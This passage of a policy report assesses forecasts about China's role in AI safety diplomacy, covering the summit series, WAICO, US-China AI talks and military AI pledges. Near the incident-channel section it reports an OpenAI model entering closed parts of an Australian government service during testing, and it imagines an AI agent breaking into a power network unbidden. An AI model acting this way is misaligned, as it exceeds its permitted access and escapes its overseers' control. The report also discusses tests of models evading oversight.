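Wu shared the stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, at the opening session. Later that day China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. In *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Henshall (2023) wrote that the declaration affirmed the risks of AI and committed the signatories to cooperate to identify and reduce them.

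China's participation on the second day is much less clear. Sunak chaired a meeting of what Britain described as a small group of "like-minded" representatives, and China was not on the British list of participants. Wu was also missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. The next day his ministry said he had attended the meeting and referred further questions to the British. A British spokesperson would not comment on individual countries.

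Reuters, which reported these events, offered several possible explanations. Britain may have wanted to show a united front, and Wu was junior to the other participants. Dowden had also said on the first day that China's presence might not be appropriate at some sessions. The only public evidence that Wu attended is his own ministry's statement. The ministry had an interest in saying so, but Britain could easily have denied it and did not.

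China also stayed out of that day's agreement on testing AI models, according to Reuters. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023), a favorable account from the Carnegie Endowment, instead includes China among the countries that signed a joint commitment to test models before release. Reuters is more likely to be right. When its reporters asked the Chinese ministry why China had not agreed to the testing proposal, the ministry declined to explain but apparently did not dispute the premise. Cuéllar also wrote that 28 governments made the testing commitment, which is the number of countries that signed the declaration, so he may have conflated the two documents.

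This means Sunak's boast that both groups of critics were wrong was only partly right. He did get an agreement with China, so anyone who had called that impossible was mistaken. But anyone who had predicted that China would not join the more specific agreement, reached the following day, would have been right. And people who opposed inviting China could still think the invitation was a bad idea after China accepted.

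### Worried, or afraid of being left out?

Sheehan pointed out that Beijing had long feared being excluded from international rule-making. Chinese leaders and commentators were complaining about such exclusion at the time of the summit.

On October 17, 2023, the US Department of Commerce tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. The next day Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of Chinese proposals for international cooperation on AI, at the opening of the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting tied to China's overseas infrastructure program. The initiative opposed barriers and unilateral coercive measures, which Chatham House took to be a reference to American policy. Chinese officials had probably drafted most of it before the October 17 announcement, so it is better read as a response to a year of chip controls than to the latest round. The initiative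 went beyond trade, though, and included the line about keeping AI under human control.

Wu made a similar complaint in part of the speech at Bletchley. Wu said all countries had the right to develop and use AI, which Bill Drexel of CNAS took as an allusion to the chip controls. Wu also defended the open release of AI models, which benefits China. In *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times on the eve of the summit, the security scholar Qin An accused Western countries of forming a "small circle" that shut China out.

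The October 2023 paper that Andrew Yao and other Chinese academics co-signed was also some evidence of real concern. Drexel thought they might have cleared it with officials first, because the Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions. Even so, Henshall reported, Drexel thought officials might either be worried about advanced AI or be joining the safety discussion for other benefits, such as more time for China to develop its own systems.

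A government can have both motives, since one that fears AI will also want a say in the rules. But fear of exclusion explains why China attended the Bletchley summit and signed the declaration well enough that these actions are very weak evidence that its leaders were worried about AI.

This reading doesn't change whether several of the judgments were right, because they were only about behavior. Dowden was right that China would come, whatever its reasons. The belief that Beijing would never sign a shared text on AI risk is still wrong, even though the text was easy to sign. Truss's prediction that China would break its word remains untested, because the declaration placed no new requirements on China. Her description of Beijing's attitude as "fundamentally different" is too vague to score, because it would require a comparison with Western governments, which also treat AI as a tool for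 national security.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Three more summits followed, beginning with one that South Korea and Britain co-hosted in May 2024. The hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from CSIS, a Washington think tank. China was therefore not involved when ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' Seoul Declaration on May 21. It did attend the ministers' meeting the next day, according to the list of participants in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

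That session produced the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which 27 countries and the European Union signed (Australia's Department of Industry, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The signatories agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities would pose a severe risk without safeguards. The risks they had in mind included AI that tries to evade human oversight through deception, which is close to the definition of loss of control. The Independent reported that China took part in the talks but did not sign.

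The refusal counts against reading China's attendance as a sign of concern about loss of control, but it is only weak evidence of indifference. China may have objected to other parts of the text, or to endorsing a process that had excluded it from the leaders' session. Sixteen AI companies, including at least one from China, signed a separate document in Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government. They promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. However, IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that several of the companies, which it does not name, had still not published their promised safety frameworks by early 2026.

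At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement and the United States and Britain did not. That one document is weak evidence that China had become more concerned about AI risk than Britain, which had started the summit series and announced one of the first two government AI safety institutes. More notably, China used the summit to launch the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which it presented as its counterpart to those institutes.

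Forecasts about the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, were fairly accurate. An Indian official had confirmed that India had invited China but would not say whether China would attend. On February 4, the Indian news agency IANS reported in *China likely to send delegation to India’s AI Summit amid improving ties* that a vice minister from the science ministry would probably lead a Chinese delegation. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group and one of the agency's sources, said that India's embassy in Beijing had already made contact about visas. Vice Minister Chen Jiachang spoke at the summit on February 19. He presented Xi's 2023 initiative and mentioned both the risks of AI and the needs of developing countries, according to Tsinghua University's I-AIIG in *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026).

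Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that China and the United States both endorsed the declaration. The number of countries and organizations endorsing it soon rose from 88 to 91. Reaching this agreement meant moving away from the summits' original subject, AI safety. The text, reproduced in Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), is mostly about access to AI, skills, energy and economic growth, and it describes nearly every initiative as voluntary or non-binding. It has a short passage on security and trust, but IAPS, an AI policy think tank, noted that it does not mention frontier AI, the most advanced systems. A country could therefore have endorsed the declaration without having any view on loss of control.

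| Summit | China's government signed | China's government did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Agreement on testing models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Neither of the two government texts | Ministerial Statement on severe risks; leaders' declaration (China not invited to that session) |
| Paris, February 2025 | Final statement (US and UK did not sign) | |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | |

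China signed three broad declarations but stayed out of the two agreements on testing and severe risk that it could most plausibly have joined. We would expect this on the deflationary reading, because a government that mainly fears exclusion will attend everything and sign general texts but has less reason to accept specific ones.

The pattern also fits Garfinkel and Heim's argument that China is more likely to accept rules it has helped to write. Britain had publicly left China off the list for the meeting on testing, and the hosts in Seoul had kept it out of the leaders' session. To tell the explanations apart, we would need to see China help draft a specific agreement on severe risks and then sign or refuse it. The New Delhi summit came closest in one respect, because Liang Zheng, a Tsinghua University scholar, served as the Chinese expert in a working group and contributed recommendations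 on the final documents. But those documents contained no such agreement.

The other worry raised at the workshop, that Bletchley might be the only chance to include China, now looks too pessimistic. China kept attending the summits, and in July 2026 the UN convened its first meeting of all member states devoted to governing AI. No one can check whether including China earlier and more fully would have been more productive than those later discussions.

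### Did China build a rival venue?

The clearest early forecast about Chinese summits came from Shen Yi of Fudan University in Shanghai. On the eve of the Bletchley summit, Shen told the Global Times that Britain lacked the AI industry to lead the world on governance, and that China was able to hold a more influential global summit of its own.

China already hosted the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual trade fair and conference in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) there on July 26, 2025, with headquarters provisionally planned for Shanghai. He warned of an emerging "monopoly" in AI. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described the plan as a bid to challenge American influence over AI rules.

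For a while it was unclear how serious the proposal was. In New Delhi, Chen advertised the next Shanghai conference but did not mention the new organization. China sent a smaller delegation and made fewer announcements than in Paris, possibly because the summit coincided with the Chinese New Year. IAPS asked whether Beijing would push its plans for global governance harder in Shanghai that summer. It did, but because IAPS only posed a question, this report gives no verdict on it.

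Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the organization's founding agreement on July 16, 2026. The signatories included Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos, and the agreement commits the organization to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The next day Xi gave a keynote speech at the conference for the first time in its nine-year history. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026), representatives of 102 countries and international organizations attended, and a vice-mayor called the event "China's first high-level diplomatic event in the AI sector".

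Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China was the first country to ratify it and that the organization, which was still being set up, had 38 founding members.

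The parts of Shen's forecast that can be checked have held up. China held a large summit and persuaded dozens of governments to sign a treaty, which none of the four summits in the British-led series had attempted. But "more influential" is too vague to score. The New Delhi summit also drew delegates from more than 100 countries, and no major Western democracy was among WAICO's first 29 signatories.

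Whether WAICO is a rival depends partly on what it is meant to compete with. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese business outlet Caixin, described it as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organization a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His attendance is some evidence that he didn't see it as a threat, but weaker evidence about Beijing's aims, since a secretary-general has good reasons not to snub a project that a permanent member of the Security Council has just launched.

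Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) set out both interpretations in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a report for the Asia Society, an American nonprofit. On the competitive view, China wants to set standards and make developing countries dependent on it before the UN agrees on anything binding. On the complementary view, WAICO's program of training and access to computing closely matches a fund Guterres has proposed, so the two could work together. Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote that part of the report, judged that China's intent is competitive but WAICO's substance is complementary.

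The prediction that China would build rival venues has therefore been partly right. China built one, WAICO, and Li's remarks about monopoly strongly suggest a competitive motive. But WAICO has not so far replaced other countries' meetings. China endorsed the New Delhi Declaration seven months after it proposed WAICO, and it continues to support the UN's work on AI. Other governments also want forums they can shape. Two days before Bletchley, the G7 countries announced their own code of conduct for AI developers, without China.

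WAICO is a credible signal because it takes effort and resources, but it mostly signals China's wish to lead on AI and win support among developing countries. Xi also promised 5,000 training places for people from those countries over five years.

The Asia Society's contributors disagreed on how much the Shanghai conference revealed about concern over loss of control. Paul Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking", and one leading safety researcher joked that he could have written them himself. Kristy Loke noted that Xi distinguished risks internal to AI systems from external ones, which overlaps with the Western distinction between loss of control and misuse. Graylin, who spoke to contacts close to the regulators, heard that "safety" in practice still meant security and control of information. He also found that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese AI laboratories'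 priorities, though it was gaining attention at some safety institutions. These observations are compatible, because a leader can voice concerns that regulators and companies have not yet acted on.

Graylin and colleagues recommend watching for WAICO's first substantive work program. If it funded tests of whether people can still stop advanced AI systems, that would be much better evidence of concern than Xi's speech. In November the foreign ministry said the organization would focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries, so such tests are unlikely to be among its first projects.

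## Did Washington and Beijing manage to talk about AI risk?

They did, but not often. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk, and six months later Xi and Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The AI talks then lapsed until September 2026. Since then the two governments have agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but they have published no working rules for either.

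It was reasonable to expect China to shun talks about AI risk, because Beijing often punishes Washington by calling off security talks. It cancelled several military meetings and suspended climate talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

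The expectation that China would refuse to talk was wrong. Chinese officials went to Geneva two months before Beijing suspended the arms control talks, and Xi endorsed the nuclear statement four months after the suspension. The expectation was common and had no single author, so its failure doesn't count against any particular analyst. It is harder to establish whether China took part to reduce the risk or for some other reason.

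### From California to Geneva

The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Biden and Xi were set to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control of nuclear warheads. The report cited unnamed sources and appeared a few days before the two presidents met in California on November 15, 2023.

They made no such pledge. According to the White House, they agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. This was less than the press report had described, but Beijing agreed to talk even though Washington had tightened its limits on chip sales to China only four weeks earlier.

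The talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese one. Both governments described the meeting as constructive. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected sternly to American restrictions on their AI industry, and repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no date for another round.

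The Geneva meeting is therefore good evidence that Beijing was willing to talk, but weak evidence about what worried it. Neither government said publicly that the delegations had discussed AI systems that escape human control. China's complaint about restrictions also suggests that it attended partly to argue about chips.

### The nuclear statement

Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the statement in their accounts of the meeting.

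This was part of what the South China Morning Post had predicted a year earlier. Its prediction still counts as failed, because it was about the California meeting, which produced no pledge. On nuclear weapons, the newspaper was right about the direction the two governments were moving in but expected an agreement too soon. On autonomous weapons, the presidents had still not agreed to a ban by the time of the Lima meeting, so timing does not explain that error.

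The later statement makes it more likely that the newspaper's sources were describing a real negotiation, but it doesn't prove it, because the idea was already public. In 2021, NSCAI had recommended seeking such a pledge.

The choice of deadline can decide who looks like the better forecaster. Imagine an optimist who in early November 2023 gave an 80 percent chance to a nuclear pledge at the California meeting, and the same chance to a pledge by the end of 2024. A skeptic gave 10 percent to both. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, would be:

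| | Pledge at the California meeting (did not happen) | Pledge by the end of 2024 (happened) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Skeptic | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The skeptic scores far better than the other forecaster on the earlier deadline but far worse on the later one. Someone comparing them in December 2023 would have concluded that the skeptic understood Beijing better, and would have had to reconsider a year later.

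The nuclear pledge probably required China to give up very little. China's leaders keep control of nuclear decisions themselves, and Kania had found in 2017 that senior Chinese officers dislike delegating even minor decisions. A promise to keep doing what the leadership already wants to do is weak evidence of concern. The same is true for the United States, which had already adopted the principle as policy.

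The statement is relevant to the kind of loss of control in which people passively give it up, since handing a launch decision to an AI system would be an extreme case. It doesn't address systems that actively resist correction. It also doesn't rule out using AI for early warning or to advise commanders, which could shape a decision that a person formally makes.

Despite this agreement, the Geneva talks had no second round. Biden left office in January 2025, and the subject lapsed for the first year of Donald Trump's second term. An analyst who expected Geneva to start a regular process would have been wrong for more than two years. Two American administrations also failed to arrange another meeting, so it would be unfair to blame the lapse on Chinese reluctance alone.

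### The talks resume

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to establish a government dialogue on AI (Sheehan, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, July 2026).

Officials discussed AI at trade talks in New York on September 20, where Vice Premier He Lifeng met the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives AI one sentence, at the end of its account of the economic talks. Four days after the talks, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the discussion the two sides' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva meeting had taken place earlier, outside that mechanism.

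Bessent gave a fuller account, saying the hotline and dialogue were meant to help the two sides agree on major AI risks such as runaway agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. Loss of control was therefore explicitly on the agenda, at least in the American description.

Xi then came to Washington for a state visit, and on September 25 and 26 the two governments published what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report reposted by ChinaTechNews, quotes both texts. They match closely, and both establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. They differ on when the next exchange would occur: the White House wrote "by November 2026", and China's State Council wrote "in November 2026".

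The two governments also used different names for the forum. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, in place of "artificial intelligence". The State Council called it the AI Dialogue. This is a small difference, but it suggests that an American description of what Xi agreed to may go further than the Chinese one.

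The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries. This work is separate from the AI channel, but the two could overlap if an AI system caused a military incident.

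Officials from the two countries soon disagreed about how the dialogue related to global AI governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. On September 28 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, was asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo said China was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China had taken the same position in Geneva. The two governments can still run a hotline without resolving this disagreement, but the disagreement will limit how far the dialogue can grow.

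The most detailed Chinese agenda came in early October from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side explained that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The article suggested that in those talks the governments would need to decide what counts as a major risk and which model behavior amounts to serious loss of control. They would also need to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side failed to report.

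The article's wording is unusually clear because it uses *shikong*, "out of control", and a word for escape, neither of which has the double meaning of *anquan*. This makes it much better evidence that people close to the Chinese negotiators were thinking about loss of control than another official call for "safe/secure and controllable" AI would be. But it is commentary, and the ministries involved have not published such an agenda themselves.

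### What came out of Shenzhen?

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said that Trump and Xi would advance the new dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week, and that it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

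Of these, testing before release would do the most to reduce the danger, because it could catch a problem before anyone needed a hotline. But it was also the item with the least confirmation from China. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary did not list testing or human authority among the subjects for discussion.

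Trump and Xi met on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed how to define it. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and neither government has published a list of guardrails, so the reported agreement can't yet be counted as a specific commitment. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump also rejected global regulation of AI.

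The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement. He told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. This could become the most important result of the year's diplomacy, but there are two reasons for caution.

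Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He first said it covered "any military decisions", which would include a single drone choosing a target. Later in the same interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." An army could keep that narrower promise by having a general order an attack and then leaving every later decision to machines. Generals are unlikely to want an army that starts wars by itself, so either side would give up almost nothing by accepting the narrower version.

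Second, the Chinese account doesn't include the military pledge. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is a general appeal that doesn't mention weapons or military operations, though it is compatible with what Bessent described, and Xi may well have agreed to the pledge at the meeting. In Lima, by contrast, both governments had published the nuclear commitment. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November 28 neither side had explained how the military pledge would work.

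Xi's sentence is some evidence of Chinese attitudes. It mentions human control alongside *anquan* risk, which makes the word less ambiguous than usual, and China's leader said it to his most important rival. But it was a speech, and leaders can easily say such things without acting on them.

The accounts that the two governments and their officials gave of these meetings overlap less than the word "agreed" suggests:

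| Meeting | Both sides reported | Only the American side reported | Only the Chinese side reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | A constructive exchange on AI | Concern about Chinese misuse of AI | Objection to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | | |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Agreement on the term "super intelligence" | A next round fixed for November itself |
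| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A conversation about AI | A human role in major military operations | Xi's call to keep AI under human control |

### Has the dialogue met?

The answer depends on whether the AI discussion between Bessent and He in New York on September 20 counts as a meeting. China's commerce ministry counted it as a dialogue, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) likewise called the November meeting the "next round". But the discussion took place on the margins of tariff talks, before the presidents formally established the dialogue.

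By December 5, neither government had publicly reported holding the formal session promised for November. As of November 17, they had not announced a date for it separate from the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes. A photo caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), which the business outlet Caixin published on November 24, still described the session as scheduled for that month.

It seems fairest to say that the September promise was not visibly kept, though the loose American wording makes a firmer judgment difficult. The White House had promised only an "exchange", and the conversation between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen could count as one. Xinhua had described a coming "next round" of talks between officials, and the conversation is harder to describe that way. Officials may also have met privately.

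The incident channel is in a similar state. Both governments agreed to it in September, but in November Bessent still described it as something they were establishing. According to EconoTimes, public statements leave unclear who would staff it, what would count as an incident, and what either side should do after receiving a warning.

These gaps could matter a great deal in a crisis. Christopher LaRoche, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, compares the channel to the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow, and warns that without shared criteria a technical event could look like an attack. Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into an American power company's network without being told to. The Americans see an intrusion from China. The Chinese government may not know about it yet, and if it does, it has to decide whether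 to admit that one of its companies has lost control of a system. Warning the Americans early could prevent retaliation, but it would also give a rival embarrassing information.

During an internal test in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered parts of a government statistics service in Australia, a country friendly to the United States, that were closed to the public. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear whether the September agreement would require a similar intrusion by an American model into a Chinese system to be reported to Beijing.

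Warnings are embarrassing to send, so use of the channel could eventually be better evidence of concern than anything the two governments have signed. A government that promptly reports a failure by one of its own companies gives up secrecy for the sake of safety, and a government indifferent to the risk would be unlikely to do that. Creating the channel requires much less of either government. Until one of them uses it, we can conclude only that both want the option of sending warnings.

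### China's record on military AI

China's behavior in larger forums helps show how much weight its promises to Washington deserve. Its 2018 paper to the United Nations on autonomous weapons, which Allen found very unconvincing, limited the proposed ban to weapons with all five of the features it listed. One of these was the ability to learn and expand the weapon's abilities in ways that exceed human expectations, which is close to loss of control.

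In 2022 China reworked the idea in a paper for the UN's expert group on these weapons. The paper proposed banning "unacceptable" systems, which had the same features as in the 2018 position, and regulating "acceptable" ones, which could be highly autonomous as long as they stayed under human control. This was more developed than the 2018 position because it allowed for rules on weapons that armies might want, but an army could still build nearly anything it was likely to use. China abstained in December 2023, when 152 countries, including the United States, voted for a General Assembly resolution asking the secretary-general to report on autonomous weapons.

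Its record at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started, is also mixed:

| Summit | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Declined | Endorsed |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Principles for military AI | Declined | Declined |

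The Call to Action, which about 60 countries endorsed, was more general than the Blueprint. China's choices here look much like its choices at the civilian AI summits, where it signed broad declarations and stayed out of more detailed agreements. In 2026, 35 of the 85 countries represented in Spain endorsed the principles. The United States also declined, so China's refusal that year doesn't show that it was less concerned than Washington.

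China's refusal in Seoul is harder to explain. In September 2024 it declined to endorse the Blueprint, which included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later Xi affirmed a very similar principle to Biden in Lima, so China is unlikely to have objected to the principle itself. It may have disliked the Blueprint's wording, which also covered the actions that inform a nuclear decision, or something else in the text. Or it may prefer to make commitments directly to Washington, as an equal, rather than in a forum that American allies run.

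If the last explanation is right, analysts who used China's refusals in multilateral forums to predict its behavior toward Washington were using the wrong evidence. One case can't establish that, but the Shenzhen pledge would be a useful second one if Beijing confirmed it, because China would again have told an American president something it had declined to sign alongside other countries.

In 2021, NSCAI warned that Chinese commitments on autonomous weapons would likely be empty. Nobody has caught China breaking the nuclear pledge, but a breach would be hard to detect. The military pledge that Bessent described would be just as hard to check, because a person can be "involved" in an operation by pressing a button, and an outside observer couldn't tell from the attack whether that person had thought about it.

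### Were binding agreements a long shot?

In August 2024, between the Geneva talks and the Lima statement, Sheehan judged that binding agreements on AI between the two countries were a long shot. That judgment has held so far, as no such agreement existed by December 2026. The nuclear commitment, the dialogue, the incident channel and the reported military pledge are all political undertakings, which either government could abandon without breaking a treaty.

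Sheehan's judgment deserves only moderate credit. He set no deadline, and an event he called a long shot could still happen without proving him wrong. Few people who followed relations between the two countries would have disagreed with him in 2024. But his judgment was more useful than the expectation that China would refuse to engage, because he distinguished talks from binding agreements. China did talk, and the two governments made commitments, but none were legally binding.

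In July 2026 Sheehan was more precise, writing that mutually binding agreements with real enforcement were "probably not possible right now". He proposed "AI safety in parallel" as an alternative, in which each country would reduce the risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and the two would share warnings and testing methods. He thought that sharing ways to test whether a model can deliberately evade its operator's control would be among the most valuable results.

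Sheehan accepts that neither side can trust what the other says about its own precautions, but argues that trust isn't necessary. The Americans can't rely on Chinese officials' word that they take a risk very seriously, but talking with those officials will often reveal whether they have thought seriously about the problem. This is a fair point about competence but less convincing about intentions, because officials may understand a danger and still work for a government that decides to accept it.

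Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, sees room for a similar start through limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. He warns that distrust could hinder even those, EconoTimes reports. Some tests are also hard to share safely, since knowing how to look for a dangerous ability can help someone build it. Sheehan proposes exchanging only methods that add much more to safety than to capability, and keeping to broader approaches when it is unclear whether a method does so.

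Sheehan's firmest advice was that the dialogue must not become a way for China to offer more safety in return for looser American export controls on chips. If that is all Chinese officials want, he wrote, Washington should walk away. The risk is real, because Bessent and He negotiate on trade as well as AI, and the commerce ministry placed their first AI discussion under the trade mechanism. China had also raised the restrictions in Geneva, even though diplomats and security officials led the delegations there.

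There is no public sign of such a bargain so far. The US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips again on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but Xi still called for cooperation on AI risk. The chip dispute remained unresolved after the meeting, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). China had also agreed to talks in 2023 within weeks of new chip controls. Both cases count against the idea that Beijing will discuss AI safety only if Washington relaxes chip controls, though Beijing may still hope that talks will eventually lead to this.

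## Was China treating AI purely as a race, or not racing at all?

A government can negotiate about the risks of a technology while competing to build it, so the talks with Washington don't settle whether China was racing. In 2023 and 2024, people in the technology industry and the AI safety community disagreed about this, often with great confidence. Some warned that China was racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Others replied that China could not compete, or did not want to. Neither view has held up well. Chinese companies have come close to the American leaders, but there is no public sign that the Chinese state has started a crash program to build AGI.

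### What did the warnings say?

Three of the people best known for the warning said something narrower than "China races without regard for safety."

In the spring of 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop developing their most complex systems for six months. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who had chaired NSCAI, opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China", as Prakash (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*. Schmidt still took the danger seriously, saying in the same interview that things "could be worse than people are saying" and that he wanted the industry to agree on guardrails. He argued that a pause would let Chinese developers gain ground, but made no claim about how careful they were.

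That argument assumes that Chinese developers would have kept up their pace during an American pause. But some of them were borrowing from American work. The Chinese model Yi-34B, for example, had almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2. A pause would also have slowed the supply of such designs, so "simply" was too strong. Because the companies never paused, no event can now contradict Schmidt. His claim therefore counts as too vague to score, even though its wording was clear.

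In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a book-length essay called *Situational Awareness*. In its chapter on China, "The Free World Must Prevail", he rated Chinese models no better than those of second-tier American laboratories. He predicted that "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", the Communist Party would make extraordinary efforts to compete, and that it could do so by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms.

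Aschenbrenner's argument about building began with chips. Chinese factories could already use a 7-nanometer process, the generation Nvidia had used for its A100. He estimated that an equivalent Nvidia chip delivered only two to three times more performance per dollar than Huawei's Ascend 910B. He thought electricity would limit the largest data centers more than chips would, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He expected American laboratories to be far ahead on algorithms, an advantage perhaps equivalent to having a computing cluster ten times larger. But he considered their security so poor that China could steal the algorithms or the finished models.

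Aschenbrenner wrote, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP." He allowed that the Party might decide AI threatened its power and stifle it with regulation, but he would not count on that. He also warned that China could overtake the United States if it was willing to be less cautious, though he offered no evidence that its laboratories were already careless.

His most interesting argument was about treaties, which he called "fanciful". He reasoned that a government that believes in AGI strongly enough to fear it will also believe that a lag of a few months could become permanent. If he is right, evidence that Beijing worries about loss of control is not evidence that it will hold back. The argument is weaker if leaders think an uncontrolled system would threaten them as much as a rival's controlled one, because then winning the race wouldn't protect them.

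Jacob Helberg, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the bluntest claim. On November 19, 2024, the day the commission published its *2024 Report to Congress*, he told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", according to Martina and Tong (2024) in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*. The commission's top recommendation was a program to acquire AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. The statement about China was Helberg's own and doesn't necessarily represent the whole commission's view. Helberg was also a senior adviser to the head of Palantir, a company that sells AI to militaries. That interest doesn't make him wrong, but it is a good reason to ask for his evidence.

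### What did the denials say?

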